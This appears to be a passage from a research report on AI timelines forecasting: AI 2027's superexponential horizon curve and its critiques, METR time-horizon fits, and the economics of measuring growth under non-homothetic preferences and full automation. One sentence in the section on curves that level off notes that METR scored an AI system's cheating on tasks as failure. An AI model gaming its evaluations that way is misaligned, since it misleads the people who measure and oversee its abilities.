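The shrinking-doubling curve became well known through *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its accompanying timelines model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes. It gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and later doublings are each 10% shorter than the last. On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The model used the curve only until the horizon reached a threshold, which one forecaster set at six weeks of human work and another at ten years.

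In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the forecasters had not explained why they chose the 10% figure and had not varied it in their simulations, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The date of infinity, T/α, also does not depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

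titotal then fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well. One was the shrinking-doubling curve, and it became infinite by 2030. The other was a gentler curve, which gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Eli Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many curves fit the data. They defended the superexponential one mainly on conceptual grounds:

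- An AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If companies can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), the horizon has to reach infinity at some finite point.
- Very long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore require fewer new abilities than going from one minute to two.

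The first argument is fairly convincing about where the curve ends, if human time is the right measure of a task, but it is much less informative about when the curve starts to bend. Horizons could grow exponentially until they reached several years and only then shoot upwards. Lifland thought such a delay unlikely, but his intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks to months, and that the model's curve was too aggressive at shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian's results don't support steadily easier doublings at short horizons either, since the tenfold step after 30 minutes was harder than the one before it. However, they measured difficulty by success rates, not by the compute needed to make progress.

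The response to the nanosecond problem was that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on today's doubling time. With α at 10%, the curve becomes infinite after 35 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and after 70 months if it is 7 months.

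titotal's criticism also led to the discovery of a bug, which happened to concern the shape of another curve. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast when superhuman coders arrived. The code filled in the values between by interpolating the whole multiplier, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87. The endpoints are the same in both versions, but the fix delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. With every correction included, from titotal and others, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

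The AI Futures Model replaced the earlier model in December 2025 and kept its functional form. The median reduction per doubling fell from 10% to 8%, and Lifland wrote that the original 45% weight on superexponential growth had been too low. The new model's timelines were still longer overall.

Changing how much shorter each doubling is than the last from 10% to 8% matters less than whether doublings get shorter at all. Moss takes 125 years of human work as the horizon at which the AI Futures forecasters expect coding to be automated. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a one-hour horizon has to double about 18 times to reach that length. If the first doubling takes four months and effective compute grows steadily, these doublings take 72 months at a constant doubling time, 39 months with an 8% reduction per doubling and 34 months with a 10% reduction.

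### Curves that level off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. An S-curve looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point and approaches a ceiling. METR had also fitted one and placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, which implies that growth had already begun to slow.

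Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. As they acknowledge, this comparison favours the S-curve because they fitted it to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are measured in minutes and squared, missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% counts 16 times as much as estimating a 4-minute horizon at 8 minutes. The last few systems therefore largely determine the S-curve, while a fit to logarithms gives a twofold error the same weight at any horizon length.

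Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model, in which the horizon depends on a system's basic ability multiplied by a gain from reasoning training, which teaches it to work through problems step by step. Each part follows its own S-curve. When one technology levels off just as another takes over, their product can look exponential for years. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough adds a third curve. They presented this as a plausible alternative rather than a firm prediction, and noted that their model had more parameters than METR's and that they had tested it only on the data used to fit it.

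Later measurements give the simple S-curve little support. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Leading systems had horizons of one to four hours in 2025, according to *How to game the METR plot* (2025), so if the inflection point fell in the middle of that year, the ceiling can hardly be above eight hours. METR has since measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure. Both measurements are uncertain enough that the true figures could be lower, and METR's corrections brought Opus 4.6 down to between five and eight hours. But neither measurement suggests that growth had begun to level off in mid-2025.

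Moss compared the possible shapes more evenly by fitting four trends to the same METR results with the same statistical method. The horizon grew exponentially in one, grew superexponentially in two and levelled off in the fourth. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, even when Moss added the systems from before 2024. But the curve that levelled off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually pass any horizon. Moss concluded that a forecast depends largely on the forecaster's prior beliefs about the shape.

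The two-part model has not been properly tested yet, because METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, about two months before the two-part forecast diverges from the exponential one.

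## Homothetic preferences: what economists gained and what they missed

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do and production functions give the resulting output, but neither shows how much better off people become. To estimate that, economists have to combine goods as different as bread, haircuts and computing time into one measure of consumption. They usually assume homothetic preferences, under which rich and poor households spend the same share of their money on each good.

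*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) defines preferences as homothetic if anyone who prefers bundle x to bundle y also prefers αx to αy, for every positive number α. Equivalently, a utility function with constant returns to scale, U(αx) = α · U(x), can represent them.

Suppose a household has $30,000 to spend and spends $6,000 of it, or 20%, on food. If its budget rises to $300,000 and prices stay the same, homothetic preferences imply that it still spends 20% on food, or $60,000. Price changes can alter the shares, but they alter them equally for rich and poor. Cobb-Douglas preferences are the only ones under which the shares stay constant whatever happens to prices.

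### One consumer and one price index

If everyone has the same homothetic preferences, total demand depends on total income and not on who earns it. If two households have budgets of $50,000 and $150,000 and each spends 20% on food, they spend $40,000 on food in total. They would spend the same amount if each had $100,000. A model can therefore replace millions of households with one representative consumer.

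Homothetic preferences also give a single price index. The cost of reaching utility level U is U · P, where P depends only on prices, so the same inflation rate applies to everyone. If the price of food doubles and everyone has Cobb-Douglas preferences with a food share of 20%, the cost of living rises by 15% for everyone (2^0.2 = 1.15). If the poor instead spend 50% of their budget on food and the rich 10%, it rises by 41% for the poor and 7% for the rich.

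Homothetic preferences also make steady growth easy to model. When productivity rises equally fast in every sector, relative prices and spending shares stay constant. Every sector then grows at the same rate, and the economy behaves as if it produced a single good. Such a model can reproduce the Kaldor facts, the long-run regularities that most growth models are built to match, according to Acemoglu and Guerrieri.

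### Why the order of events drops out

Statisticians calculate real growth as the average growth of the quantities of all goods, each weighted by its current share of spending. If good i has share s_i and its quantity grows at rate g_i, real consumption grows at

g = Σ s_i · g_i.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows that this average has a clear meaning when everyone has the same homothetic preferences. Write x_i for the quantity of good i, p_i for its price and U_i for the extra utility from one more unit. The proof is short:

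- The share of good i is s_i = p_i · x_i / Σ p_j · x_j.
- Consumers who take prices as given buy goods until relative prices equal relative marginal utilities. U_i can therefore replace p_i, which gives s_i = U_i · x_i / Σ U_j · x_j.
- With constant returns, Euler's theorem says that Σ U_j · x_j = U.
- Therefore g = Σ U_i · x_i · g_i / U. Since x_i · g_i is the increase in the quantity of good i, the sum is the increase in utility, and g is the growth rate of U.

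U depends only on what people consume at the time, so total growth between two dates doesn't depend on how consumption changed in between. Take a CES utility function with two equally weighted goods and σ = 0.5, where both quantities start at 1. Suppose the first good quadruples and the second doubles. If the first good grows first, real consumption rises by a factor of 1.6 and then by a factor of 1.67. If the second grows first, the factors are 1.33 and 2. Either way, real consumption grows by a factor of 2.67 overall.

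Suppose that people need 0.75 units of food to survive, and that their utility is ½ · ln(food − 0.75) + ½ · ln(services). With one unit of each, they spend 80% of their budget on food. Both quantities then quadruple, one after the other.

| Order of events | First step | Second step | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, then services | 2.41 | 1.86 | 4.5-fold |
| Services, then food | 1.32 | 2.41 | 3.2-fold |

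People end up with four times as much of everything in both rows, but neither figure for measured growth is 4. Measured growth is higher in the first row because food grows first, which lowers food's share of spending from 80% to 55% and gives services a larger weight by the time they grow.

Economists who study index numbers have known about this path dependence since the 1970s. Trammell and Charles Jones cite papers by Charles Hulten (1973) and by Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy (1974), and describe the problem as "commonly ignored". Trammell adds that if technology can follow any path, only homothetic preferences that everyone shares rule the problem out. Bellaïche showed in 2010 that weaker conditions are enough if they restrict preferences and technology together.

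Economists could easily forget the problem because it cannot arise in most of their models. According to Trammell, the few who study very long-run growth overwhelmingly assume common, homothetic preferences, which make "real growth" a well-behaved quantity. That assumption is false in the actual economy that growth statistics measure.

### Engel's law and the move out of farming

Evidence against homothetic preferences dates to the nineteenth century, when the statistician Ernst Engel (1821–1896) found that households spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer. Mestieri's lecture slides, *Structural Transformation*, describe how researchers have since confirmed Engel's law across households and countries and found similar patterns for other kinds of spending.

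Whole economies change in the same direction as they grow richer. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Growth and Structural Transformation*, assembled two centuries of data for ten countries that are now rich. As income per person rose, farming's share of employment and of output at current prices fell, while the share of services rose. Manufacturing's share typically rises at first and falls later.

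The shift out of farming doesn't by itself disprove homothetic preferences, because changing prices could also explain it. Suppose preferences are homothetic, food and services are complements, and productivity rises faster in farming. Food becomes relatively cheap, people buy only a little more of it, and its share of spending falls.

Two further observations count against prices as the whole explanation. Under a homothetic CES function, a rise in the relative price of services changes spending and quantities as follows:

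- relative spending on services changes in proportion to (relative price)^(1−σ);
- the relative quantity of services changes in proportion to (relative price)^(−σ).

If σ is 0.5 and the relative price of services doubles, spending on services rises 41% relative to other goods, while the quantity bought falls 29% relative to other goods. In the data, relative spending and relative quantities move in the same direction.

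The size of the shift is also a problem. In a homothetic CES model, spending on goods relative to services can fall at most as fast as the relative price of goods, and it falls that fast only when σ is zero. Buera and Kaboski pointed out in 2009 that relative spending has fallen faster than the relative price, so falling prices alone cannot produce the observed shift in such a model.

### Preferences that change with income

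The simplest replacement gives people a minimum need for food. Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie (2001), in *Beyond Balanced Growth*, used a version of these Stone-Geary preferences to combine steady overall growth with the movement of labour out of farming. In the Cobb-Douglas version, consumption of food F, manufactured goods M and services S adds up to

C = (F − f̄)^a · M^b · (S + s̄)^(1−a−b).

Here f̄ is the food people need before they gain anything from eating more, and s̄ acts like services they have without paying, such as cooking and care at home. As income rises, the fixed need for food takes a smaller share of the budget and people start to buy more services.

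Stone-Geary preferences still allow a single representative consumer. They belong, like homothetic preferences, to the wider class of Gorman preferences, as Vieira, Bucci and Marsiglio, in *Welfare and Convergence Speed in the Ramsey Model*, note. But they make steady growth harder to obtain. Write P for the price index of C. Total spending is then

P · C + p_F · f̄ − p_S · s̄.

Kongsamut and colleagues assume equal productivity growth in all sectors, so prices stay constant and the last two terms never grow. The total can grow at exactly the same rate as the rest of the economy only if these terms cancel:

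p_F · f̄ = p_S · s̄.

Prices in the model depend on productivity, so this knife-edge condition holds only if people's need for food matches the relative productivity of farms and service firms. Nothing in the economy would make them match. Ngai and Pissarides objected that the condition violates the "complete independence of preferences and technologies" that economists normally assume.

The condition matters less as the economy grows, because a fixed amount becomes negligible relative to rising output. Herrendorf and colleagues concluded that economists may have paid too much attention to exact steady growth and would do better to accept an approximation. They argue that a multi-sector model with approximately steady growth can account for many features of the US record.

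A more serious weakness is that the effect of income fades as people get richer, until f̄ and s̄ hardly matter and the preferences are practically homothetic again. The model also implies that people in very poor countries buy no services, and it cannot reproduce the rise and fall of manufacturing.

In 2014, Timo Boppart proposed preferences in which the effect of income persists. He specified the utility that a household gets from spending E when goods cost P_G and services cost P_S:

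V = (1/η) · (E/P_S)^η − (ν/κ) · (P_G/P_S)^κ + constant.

The share of spending on goods follows from this formula:

share of goods = ν · (P_S/E)^η · (P_G/P_S)^κ.

If η is 0.2, each doubling of spending at constant prices lowers the share of goods by 13%, whether the household is middle-class or rich. The model reproduces the difference between rich and poor households without a knife-edge link between tastes and productivity, but it makes other convenient assumptions. Boppart kept the interest rate constant by letting capital alone produce new capital at a fixed rate. The preferences allow only two categories with different responses to income, and they tie the strength of income effects to the response to prices.

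That kind of link is common. Under additive preferences, where total utility is a sum with one term for each good, goods with small budget shares have a demand response to their own price that is roughly proportional to their demand response to income. Angus Deaton tested additive preferences and concluded in 1974 that they were "almost certain to be invalid in practice". If additive preferences also have a constant elasticity of substitution, they must be homothetic.

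Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, avoided both restrictions by defining consumption C implicitly. In their non-homothetic CES function, C is the number that solves

Σ Ω_i^(1/σ) · (C_i / C^(ε_i))^((σ−1)/σ) = 1.

C_i is the quantity of good i and Ω_i its weight. The new parameter, ε_i, determines how demand for the good responds to income. If every ε_i is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary CES function. Otherwise, spending on good i relative to good j (ω_i/ω_j) follows

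ln(ω_i/ω_j) = (1 − σ) · ln(p_i/p_j) + (1 − σ)(ε_i − ε_j) · ln C + constant.

The first term is the effect of prices and the second is the effect of income. Neither effect fades as people get richer. A good can begin as a luxury and become a necessity once spending has moved towards goods with a higher ε, so manufacturing can rise and then fall.

The table compares these preferences with Stone-Geary preferences at constant prices, using invented parameters that give both the same starting shares. In the Stone-Geary case, a is 0.1, b is 0.3 and f̄ and s̄ each equal half of initial spending. In the other case, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.5 for food, 1 for manufactured goods and 1.5 for services. Each cell gives the shares of food, manufactured goods and services in that order.

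| Spending multiplied by | Homothetic | Stone-Geary | Non-homothetic CES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 30 / 10% | 60 / 30 / 10% | 60 / 30 / 10% |
| 5 | 60 / 30 / 10% | 20 / 30 / 50% | 44 / 36 / 20% |
| 50 | 60 / 30 / 10% | 11 / 30 / 59% | 25 / 38 / 37% |
| 500 | 60 / 30 / 10% | 10 / 30 / 60% | 13 / 33 / 54% |
| 5,000 | 60 / 30 / 10% | 10 / 30 / 60% | 7 / 26 / 67% |

With Stone-Geary preferences, almost all of the shift in spending happens during the first fiftyfold increase, whereas with the non-homothetic CES function spending never stops shifting toward services, which eventually account for nearly all of it.

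Comin and colleagues estimated their function with household surveys from the United States and India and with postwar data from 39 countries. In a 2020 draft of their paper, income effects account for over 73% of the movement of employment between sectors within countries. Boppart had found roughly equal roles for income and prices. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to functional form, because the preferences assumed in earlier models either made income effects fade or tied them to price effects.

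The 73% is a share of the movement the estimated model predicts, so it doesn't measure how much of the actual movement the model explains. The evidence for lasting income effects is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentage. When Comin and colleagues split their data from rich countries at the median income, they could not reject the hypothesis that income effects were equal in the two halves. Estimates from India were also very similar to those from the United States. But nobody has observed households with hundreds of times today's American incomes, so the lower rows of the table still depend on the chosen functional form.

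### How much measured growth changes

Allowing for income effects changes the estimated growth of living standards as well as the explanation for that growth. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2023) studies Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and pull down average growth. If income effects or changing tastes caused the shift between sectors, the cost disease is twice as important for the paper's preferred measure of welfare as it would be if price changes had caused the shift.

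An invented example shows how a factor of two can arise. Suppose the quantity of goods grows by 3% a year and the quantity of services by 1%, while the share of services rises steadily from 40% to 80% because people are getting richer.

| Weights used | Average share of services | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the first year | 40% | 2.2% |
| Shares updated every year | 60% | 1.8% |
| Shares in the last year | 80% | 1.4% |

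Conventional statistics update spending shares over time, so the shift to services lowers measured growth by 0.4 percentage points. Baqaee and Burstein instead ask how much income people would have needed under the old conditions to be as well off as they are now. People as rich as today's would have wanted plenty of services from the start, so if prices don't affect the shares, the final year's shares apply to the whole period and the reduction in growth is 0.8 points.

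*Measuring growth in consumer welfare with income-dependent preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2022) corrects US consumption growth for the way preferences change with income. The conventional method underestimates real consumption per household in 1955, measured at 2019 prices, by 11.5%. The correction lowers annual growth between 1955 and 2019 by 0.18 percentage points, which is larger than the well-known bias that arises because people switch to products whose prices have risen less.

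Measured growth falls because inflation was lower for the products that people buy more of as they get richer. A household that kept its 1955 standard of living would have gone on buying more of the other products, whose prices rose faster, so reproducing that standard at 2019 prices costs more than average inflation suggests. The method estimates these differences from the inflation rates of households with different incomes, according to *Measuring Price Inflation and Growth in Economic Well-Being with Income-Dependent Preferences* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog.

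### Uzawa's theorem and steady income shares

Economists made a similar choice about production. A theorem that Hirofumi Uzawa published in 1961 limits the kinds of technical progress that are compatible with steady growth. Suppose the number of workers L is constant, production has constant returns, and output and capital both grow at rate g. Today's output is F(K₀, L). After t years, output and capital are both e^(gt) times as large, so

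Y_t = e^(gt) · F(K₀, L) = F(e^(gt) · K₀, e^(gt) · L) = F(K_t, e^(gt) · L).

Technological progress therefore affects output as if it had multiplied the workforce, whatever actually changed inside firms. Output in year t is what today's technology would produce with that year's capital and e^(gt) times as many workers.

Growth models therefore tend to assume that technology raises only the productivity of labour, unless production is Cobb-Douglas, where it makes no difference which input improves. Under other CES functions, better machines change the split of income between capital and labour. If capital earns a third of income and each machine becomes ten times as productive, capital's share falls to 5% with σ at 0.5 and rises to 61% with σ at 2. To keep shares steady, a modeller has to rule out lasting gains in machine productivity or offset them with something else.

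Automation is hard to describe in such a model. In the Cobb-Douglas function Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a), better technology raises A, which increases wages in the same proportion as output. If tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form and machines perform a fraction a of them, automation raises a, which the usual model holds constant. Raising a from one-third to one-half would cut labour's share from 67% to 50%, and output would have to grow by a third to keep wages unchanged.

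Uzawa's theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply that technology actually works by improving workers. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, for example, capital's share can hold steady because machines keep taking over new tasks. An economist who saw only output, capital and income shares could describe that economy as one where technology improves workers, and would miss the automation. The two descriptions would no longer match if machines ran out of new tasks or took them over much faster.

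### Where the convenient forms work

For modest changes in a fixed set of goods, these assumptions introduce little error. In the earlier example, measured growth was 4.5-fold or 3.2-fold when food and services both quadrupled, depending on which grew first. If both grow by only 2%, measured growth is 2.01% or 1.99%, a difference too small for any statistical office to detect.

Jaravel and Lashkari's correction of 0.18 points a year adds up over decades, but it doesn't change the conclusion that American households became much better off after 1955. Trammell criticises real GDP but accepts that it is a good guide to prosperity when comparing countries or distant periods in the same country. Constant income shares were also a reasonable approximation for economists explaining a century in which labour's share had moved little. Simple equations let them study saving, taxes and business cycles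 without modelling every household and industry.

These forms can be inaccurate even over a short period if spending changes abruptly. In the Covid-19 recession, people's tastes shifted within weeks, and Baqaee and Burstein found that chain-weighted real consumption and real GDP were unreliable measures of welfare and production. People were still buying mostly the same goods as a few months earlier. When new goods appear, conventional growth figures can diverge from living standards even over long periods of steady growth.

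## Growth and welfare after full automation when preferences are not homothetic

Forecasts of explosive growth usually assume that machines will eventually be able to make everything, including more machines. Trammell sets out the argument in its simplest form. Suppose there are K robots, each robot produces enough in a year to build A new ones, and people devote a share s of output to building robots and consume the rest. Output is A · K and the number of new robots is s · A · K, so

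growth rate of robots and output = s · A.

With 100 robots, A = 2 and s = 0.2, the economy adds 40 robots in the first year and grows by 40%. If robots don't wear out, it keeps growing at that rate without any improvement in technology. If robots also get better at building robots, A rises and growth accelerates until A reaches its physical limit.

That limit may be very high. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell treats this as a loose lower bound on how fast robots could multiply. Evolution did not maximise breeding speed, and a robot economy could split the work along a long, specialised supply chain. With a saving rate of 20%, an A of 250,000 would make the economy grow about 50,000-fold a year, as long as natural resources held out.

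The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that models of this type depend on an exact parameter value. If output is A · K^α and α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually stop the explosion. This is correct about the very long run, but diminishing returns may take a long time to matter. If α is 0.95, the growth rate halves only after the number of robots has risen a millionfold.

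Inferring GDP growth from robot growth is less secure. The equation treats everything robots make as a single good, which is valid if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. But real GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending. GDP grows more slowly than s · A if people shift their spending towards goods that robots are slow to get better at making, and faster if they shift it towards goods that robots quickly get better at making.

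This objection depends on progress being faster for some goods than for others. If robots could make every good and relative costs never changed, GDP would grow at s · A whatever people bought. Growth can also be slow with homothetic preferences, because spending can still shift to slow-growing goods when goods are complements. But slow GDP growth would then mean that people were gaining slowly, whereas with non-homothetic preferences measured growth can collapse while people become far better off.

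### A new good that slows measured growth

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gave an example with two goods and the utility function

u = ln(x1) + x2.

Here x1 is the quantity of an old good and x2 the quantity of a new one. Each additional unit of the old good is worth less than the one before, while every unit of the new good is worth the same. In year 0, when people consume one unit of the old good, a technological advance automates all production and makes the new good possible. The growth rates compound continuously.

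| Period | What happens to productivity | GDP growth | GDP growth if the new good never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | Grows 2% a year for the old good | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | Grows 30% a year for both goods | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | Grows 100% a year for the old good, stops for the new one | 1.5% | 100% |

From year 0 to year 14, both goods cost the same. People keep consuming one unit of the old good and put all their extra capacity into the new one. By year 14, capacity has risen about 67-fold, so the old good accounts for 1/67 of spending. That share then stays constant, because whenever the quantity of the old good doubles, both its price and the value of another unit halve. Each doubling of the old good therefore adds 1.5% to GDP.

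Everyone is much better off with the new good. In year 14, utility is about 66 with it and 4.2 without it. Over the next ten years, utility rises by exactly 10 in both cases, while GDP rises 16% with the new good and 22,000-fold without it.

The slowdown comes from weighting growth rates by spending. It does not come from the problem economists often raise about new goods, which is that GDP omits what buyers would have been willing to pay for the first units. Here, the new good first appears at a price just high enough that nobody wants any, so GDP omits no such value.

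Because this utility function is logarithmic in the old good, GDP growth would still accelerate if output of that good did, but it would always be 1/67 of what it would have been. If utility from the old good had a ceiling instead, the good's share of spending would fall towards zero, and so would GDP growth, even if output of the good reached infinity at a definite date.

### Food and string quartets

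Another of Trammell's examples, which he also uses in his work with Jones, gives both goods a ceiling. The quantity of food grows by 5% a year. At some point someone invents string quartets, and the quantity of those grows by only 1% a year once people consume a noticeable amount. Total utility is the sum of the utility from each good, which is

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), with θ above 1.

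The ceiling is ū, and c̄ is a constant that makes utility zero when consumption is zero. At high levels of consumption, spending on food relative to quartets is roughly proportional to

(food/quartets)^(1−θ).

If θ is 2, this ratio halves every time food doubles relative to quartets, which takes about 17 years. If spending on the two is equal at some date, GDP is then growing by 3% a year. Growth falls to about 2.3% after 17 years, 1.5% after 50 and 1.1% after a century. It approaches 1%, although food output still grows by 5% a year and people have gained music.

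The example also shows that measured GDP is path dependent. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have as much food as if nobody had ever invented them, but measured GDP would be lower.

In these examples the new good grows more slowly, but real innovations can grow faster or slower than existing goods. Semiconductors, for instance, have grown much faster than musical performances. Trammell gives two reasons why inventing more goods might still slow measured growth. If the number of researchers is fixed, they have to spread their effort over more products, so each product improves more slowly. And where firms learn by producing, a new good may improve slowly at first because it is expensive and they make little of it.

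He illustrates the research effect with an economy in which the long-run growth rate is 5/n percent, where n is the number of goods that people invent. Going from one good to five makes everyone better off but cuts growth from 5% to 1%. In this economy, richer countries would still have higher GDP, and GDP would still fall in recessions and rise over the centuries. Ranking possible futures by GDP could therefore put them in exactly the wrong order, even though GDP matches living standards in the usual comparisons.

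### Every good becomes free, and growth stays the same

In the most extreme of Trammell's models, the output of every good becomes infinite in turn. Goods are numbered along a continuous line, and good n becomes free at time n. Before then, one unit of spending at time t buys 1/(n − t) units of good n, an amount that grows faster and faster as t approaches n. Consuming x units of a good gives utility of 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. Everyone has a budget of ¼.

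With this budget, people buy only goods that will become free in less than a year. They buy −ln(i) units of a good that will become free in i years. The table shows a good over its last year on sale. The spending column gives the share of spending that goes to a 1% slice of the goods on sale.

| Years until the good is free | Quantity bought | Growth of quantity, per year | Share of spending on the slice |
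|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 434% | 0.92% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2,171% | 0.18% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 4% in every row, so each of the hundred slices adds 4 percentage points to growth. GDP growth stays at 400% a year forever because people spend almost nothing on a good by the time its output explodes.

Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. If nobody invented new goods, the quantity of every good on sale would become infinite within a year and measured growth would explode.

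The 400% figure is arbitrary because it depends on how quickly goods go from first sale to free. If that took a century, the same equations would give 4% growth a year. Constant GDP growth also does not imply that GDP understates progress. Each year in this model, utility rises by 1 while measured GDP rises about 55-fold.

### Steady growth in an economy where nothing grows exponentially

Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He cites James Bessen's finding that as important categories of goods became more abundant, their share of GDP first rose, then fell once people had enough of them.

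Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2025) develops a similar idea into a general theory. Most models explain constant growth by assuming that the quantity, quality or variety of goods rises exponentially. Without population growth, this requires past ideas to help new research by exactly the right amount (β = 0 in Jones's equation for ideas). Horii argues that the evidence does not support such a precise value.

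In Horii's theory, measured growth can stay constant and positive under three conditions:

- Firms keep introducing new goods, though the number added each year need not rise.
- The quality-adjusted price of each good falls relative to newer goods as it ages.
- Very old goods take only a limited share of spending.

Suppose, for example, that the output of each good rises by a fixed amount each year, so a good's growth rate is one divided by its age in years. People always spend 25% of their money on 25-year-old goods, 50% on 50-year-old goods and 25% on 100-year-old goods. These goods grow by 4%, 2% and 1% a year, so measured growth is 2.25%. Each good's growth slows as it ages, but measured growth stays at 2.25% because spending keeps moving to newer goods.

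If automation sped up the whole life cycle of goods in this economy tenfold, measured growth would rise to 22.5%. If it only doubled the number of new goods each year, and people divided their spending across goods of different ages as before, measured growth would not change.

Horii argues that GDP growth tends to understate the rise in money-metric utility, the budget that people would need under past conditions to be as well off as they are now, because it captures only part of the benefit of new goods. He asks whether someone today would rather live 200 years ago with an arbitrarily large income. If the answer is no, then no past budget would be enough, and money-metric utility has risen infinitely.

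### Does automation make any difference?

Jess Riedel, a physicist, argued in a comment on Trammell's 2025 post that its result had little to do with new goods or automation. He kept the utility function but made both goods available from the start, with productivity always growing faster for good 1 than for good 2. At first people buy only good 1. They start to buy good 2 once they can make it cheaply enough, and its share of spending then rises towards 100%.

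If productivity grows by 10% a year for good 1 and 1% for good 2, GDP growth falls from 10% towards 1% without any automation. If automation made both rates five times as high, growth would still fall towards 5%, half the original 10%. Riedel concluded that the slowdown comes from the shape of the utility function. He saw little reason to think that AI would expose strange features of it when earlier productivity gains had not, so the past should be a reasonable guide.

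Trammell accepted that the mechanism was basically Baumol's cost disease, but people usually invoke it to argue that a few tasks that only humans can do will hold back growth. His example has no such tasks, so replying that machines will be able to do everything does not answer it.

He disagreed about the past. If AI only sped the economy along its existing path, he thought, GDP growth would reliably rise. But the advances that make full automation possible would probably also lead to products that would not otherwise exist, and output of these might grow at very different rates. An economy growing by 30% a year also soon becomes several orders of magnitude larger than today's, and unusual features of people's preferences could easily appear over so large a range.

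Trammell's 2026 essay applies the same point to another argument for explosive growth. If robots can do everything people do at 100 times the speed, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. This argument assumes that history would follow the same course with robots as without them. Some kinds of research may also have to proceed one step at a time, however many robots are available.

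Riedel is right about the mathematics. The slowdown needs only unequal productivity growth and a utility function that moves spending towards the slower good. Whether AI would cause one is an empirical question that we can't answer from Trammell's examples, because he chose the growth rates of the new goods. New goods could just as well raise the average growth rate. Trammell told Riedel that he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the direct boost from automation. Riedel expected rapid GDP growth as long as some people had goals without an upper limit, such as exploring the Andromeda galaxy.

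### Trammell's probabilities

In August 2026, Trammell roughly estimated how high growth could peak, counting only rates that last long enough for the economy to grow tenfold. He thinks full automation will probably happen. If it does, he considers the octopus calculation a natural central case, with growth peaking at one million to ten million times today's rate. He thinks it "entirely possible" that real GDP growth gets that high.

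This is his central case, but he gives only a 50% chance that the peak rate would be between ten times and a trillion times today's. He gives a 25% chance that it would be higher and a 25% chance that it would be lower, possibly even below today's rate.

Separately, he gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. The scarce thing could be natural resources, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, or the human touch. Some of these limits would restrain GDP only because people can pay for what is scarce. Banning the rental of natural beaches, for example, would make people worse off but could allow measured growth to explode.

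Combining the two gives

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2.

Trammell's median forecast is therefore that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year if today's rate is 3%. The same calculation implies about a one in six chance that the peak exceeds a trillion times today's rate. These are personal judgements, and he says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them. But they show that someone can doubt the link between automation and GDP without expecting slow growth.

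### Looking for a better measure

John Wentworth argues in *What do GDP growth curves really mean* that growth figures calculated at recent prices give almost no weight to goods that have become drastically cheaper, so they mostly track the goods that technology has not transformed. A smooth GDP curve is therefore weak evidence that technology advances smoothly.

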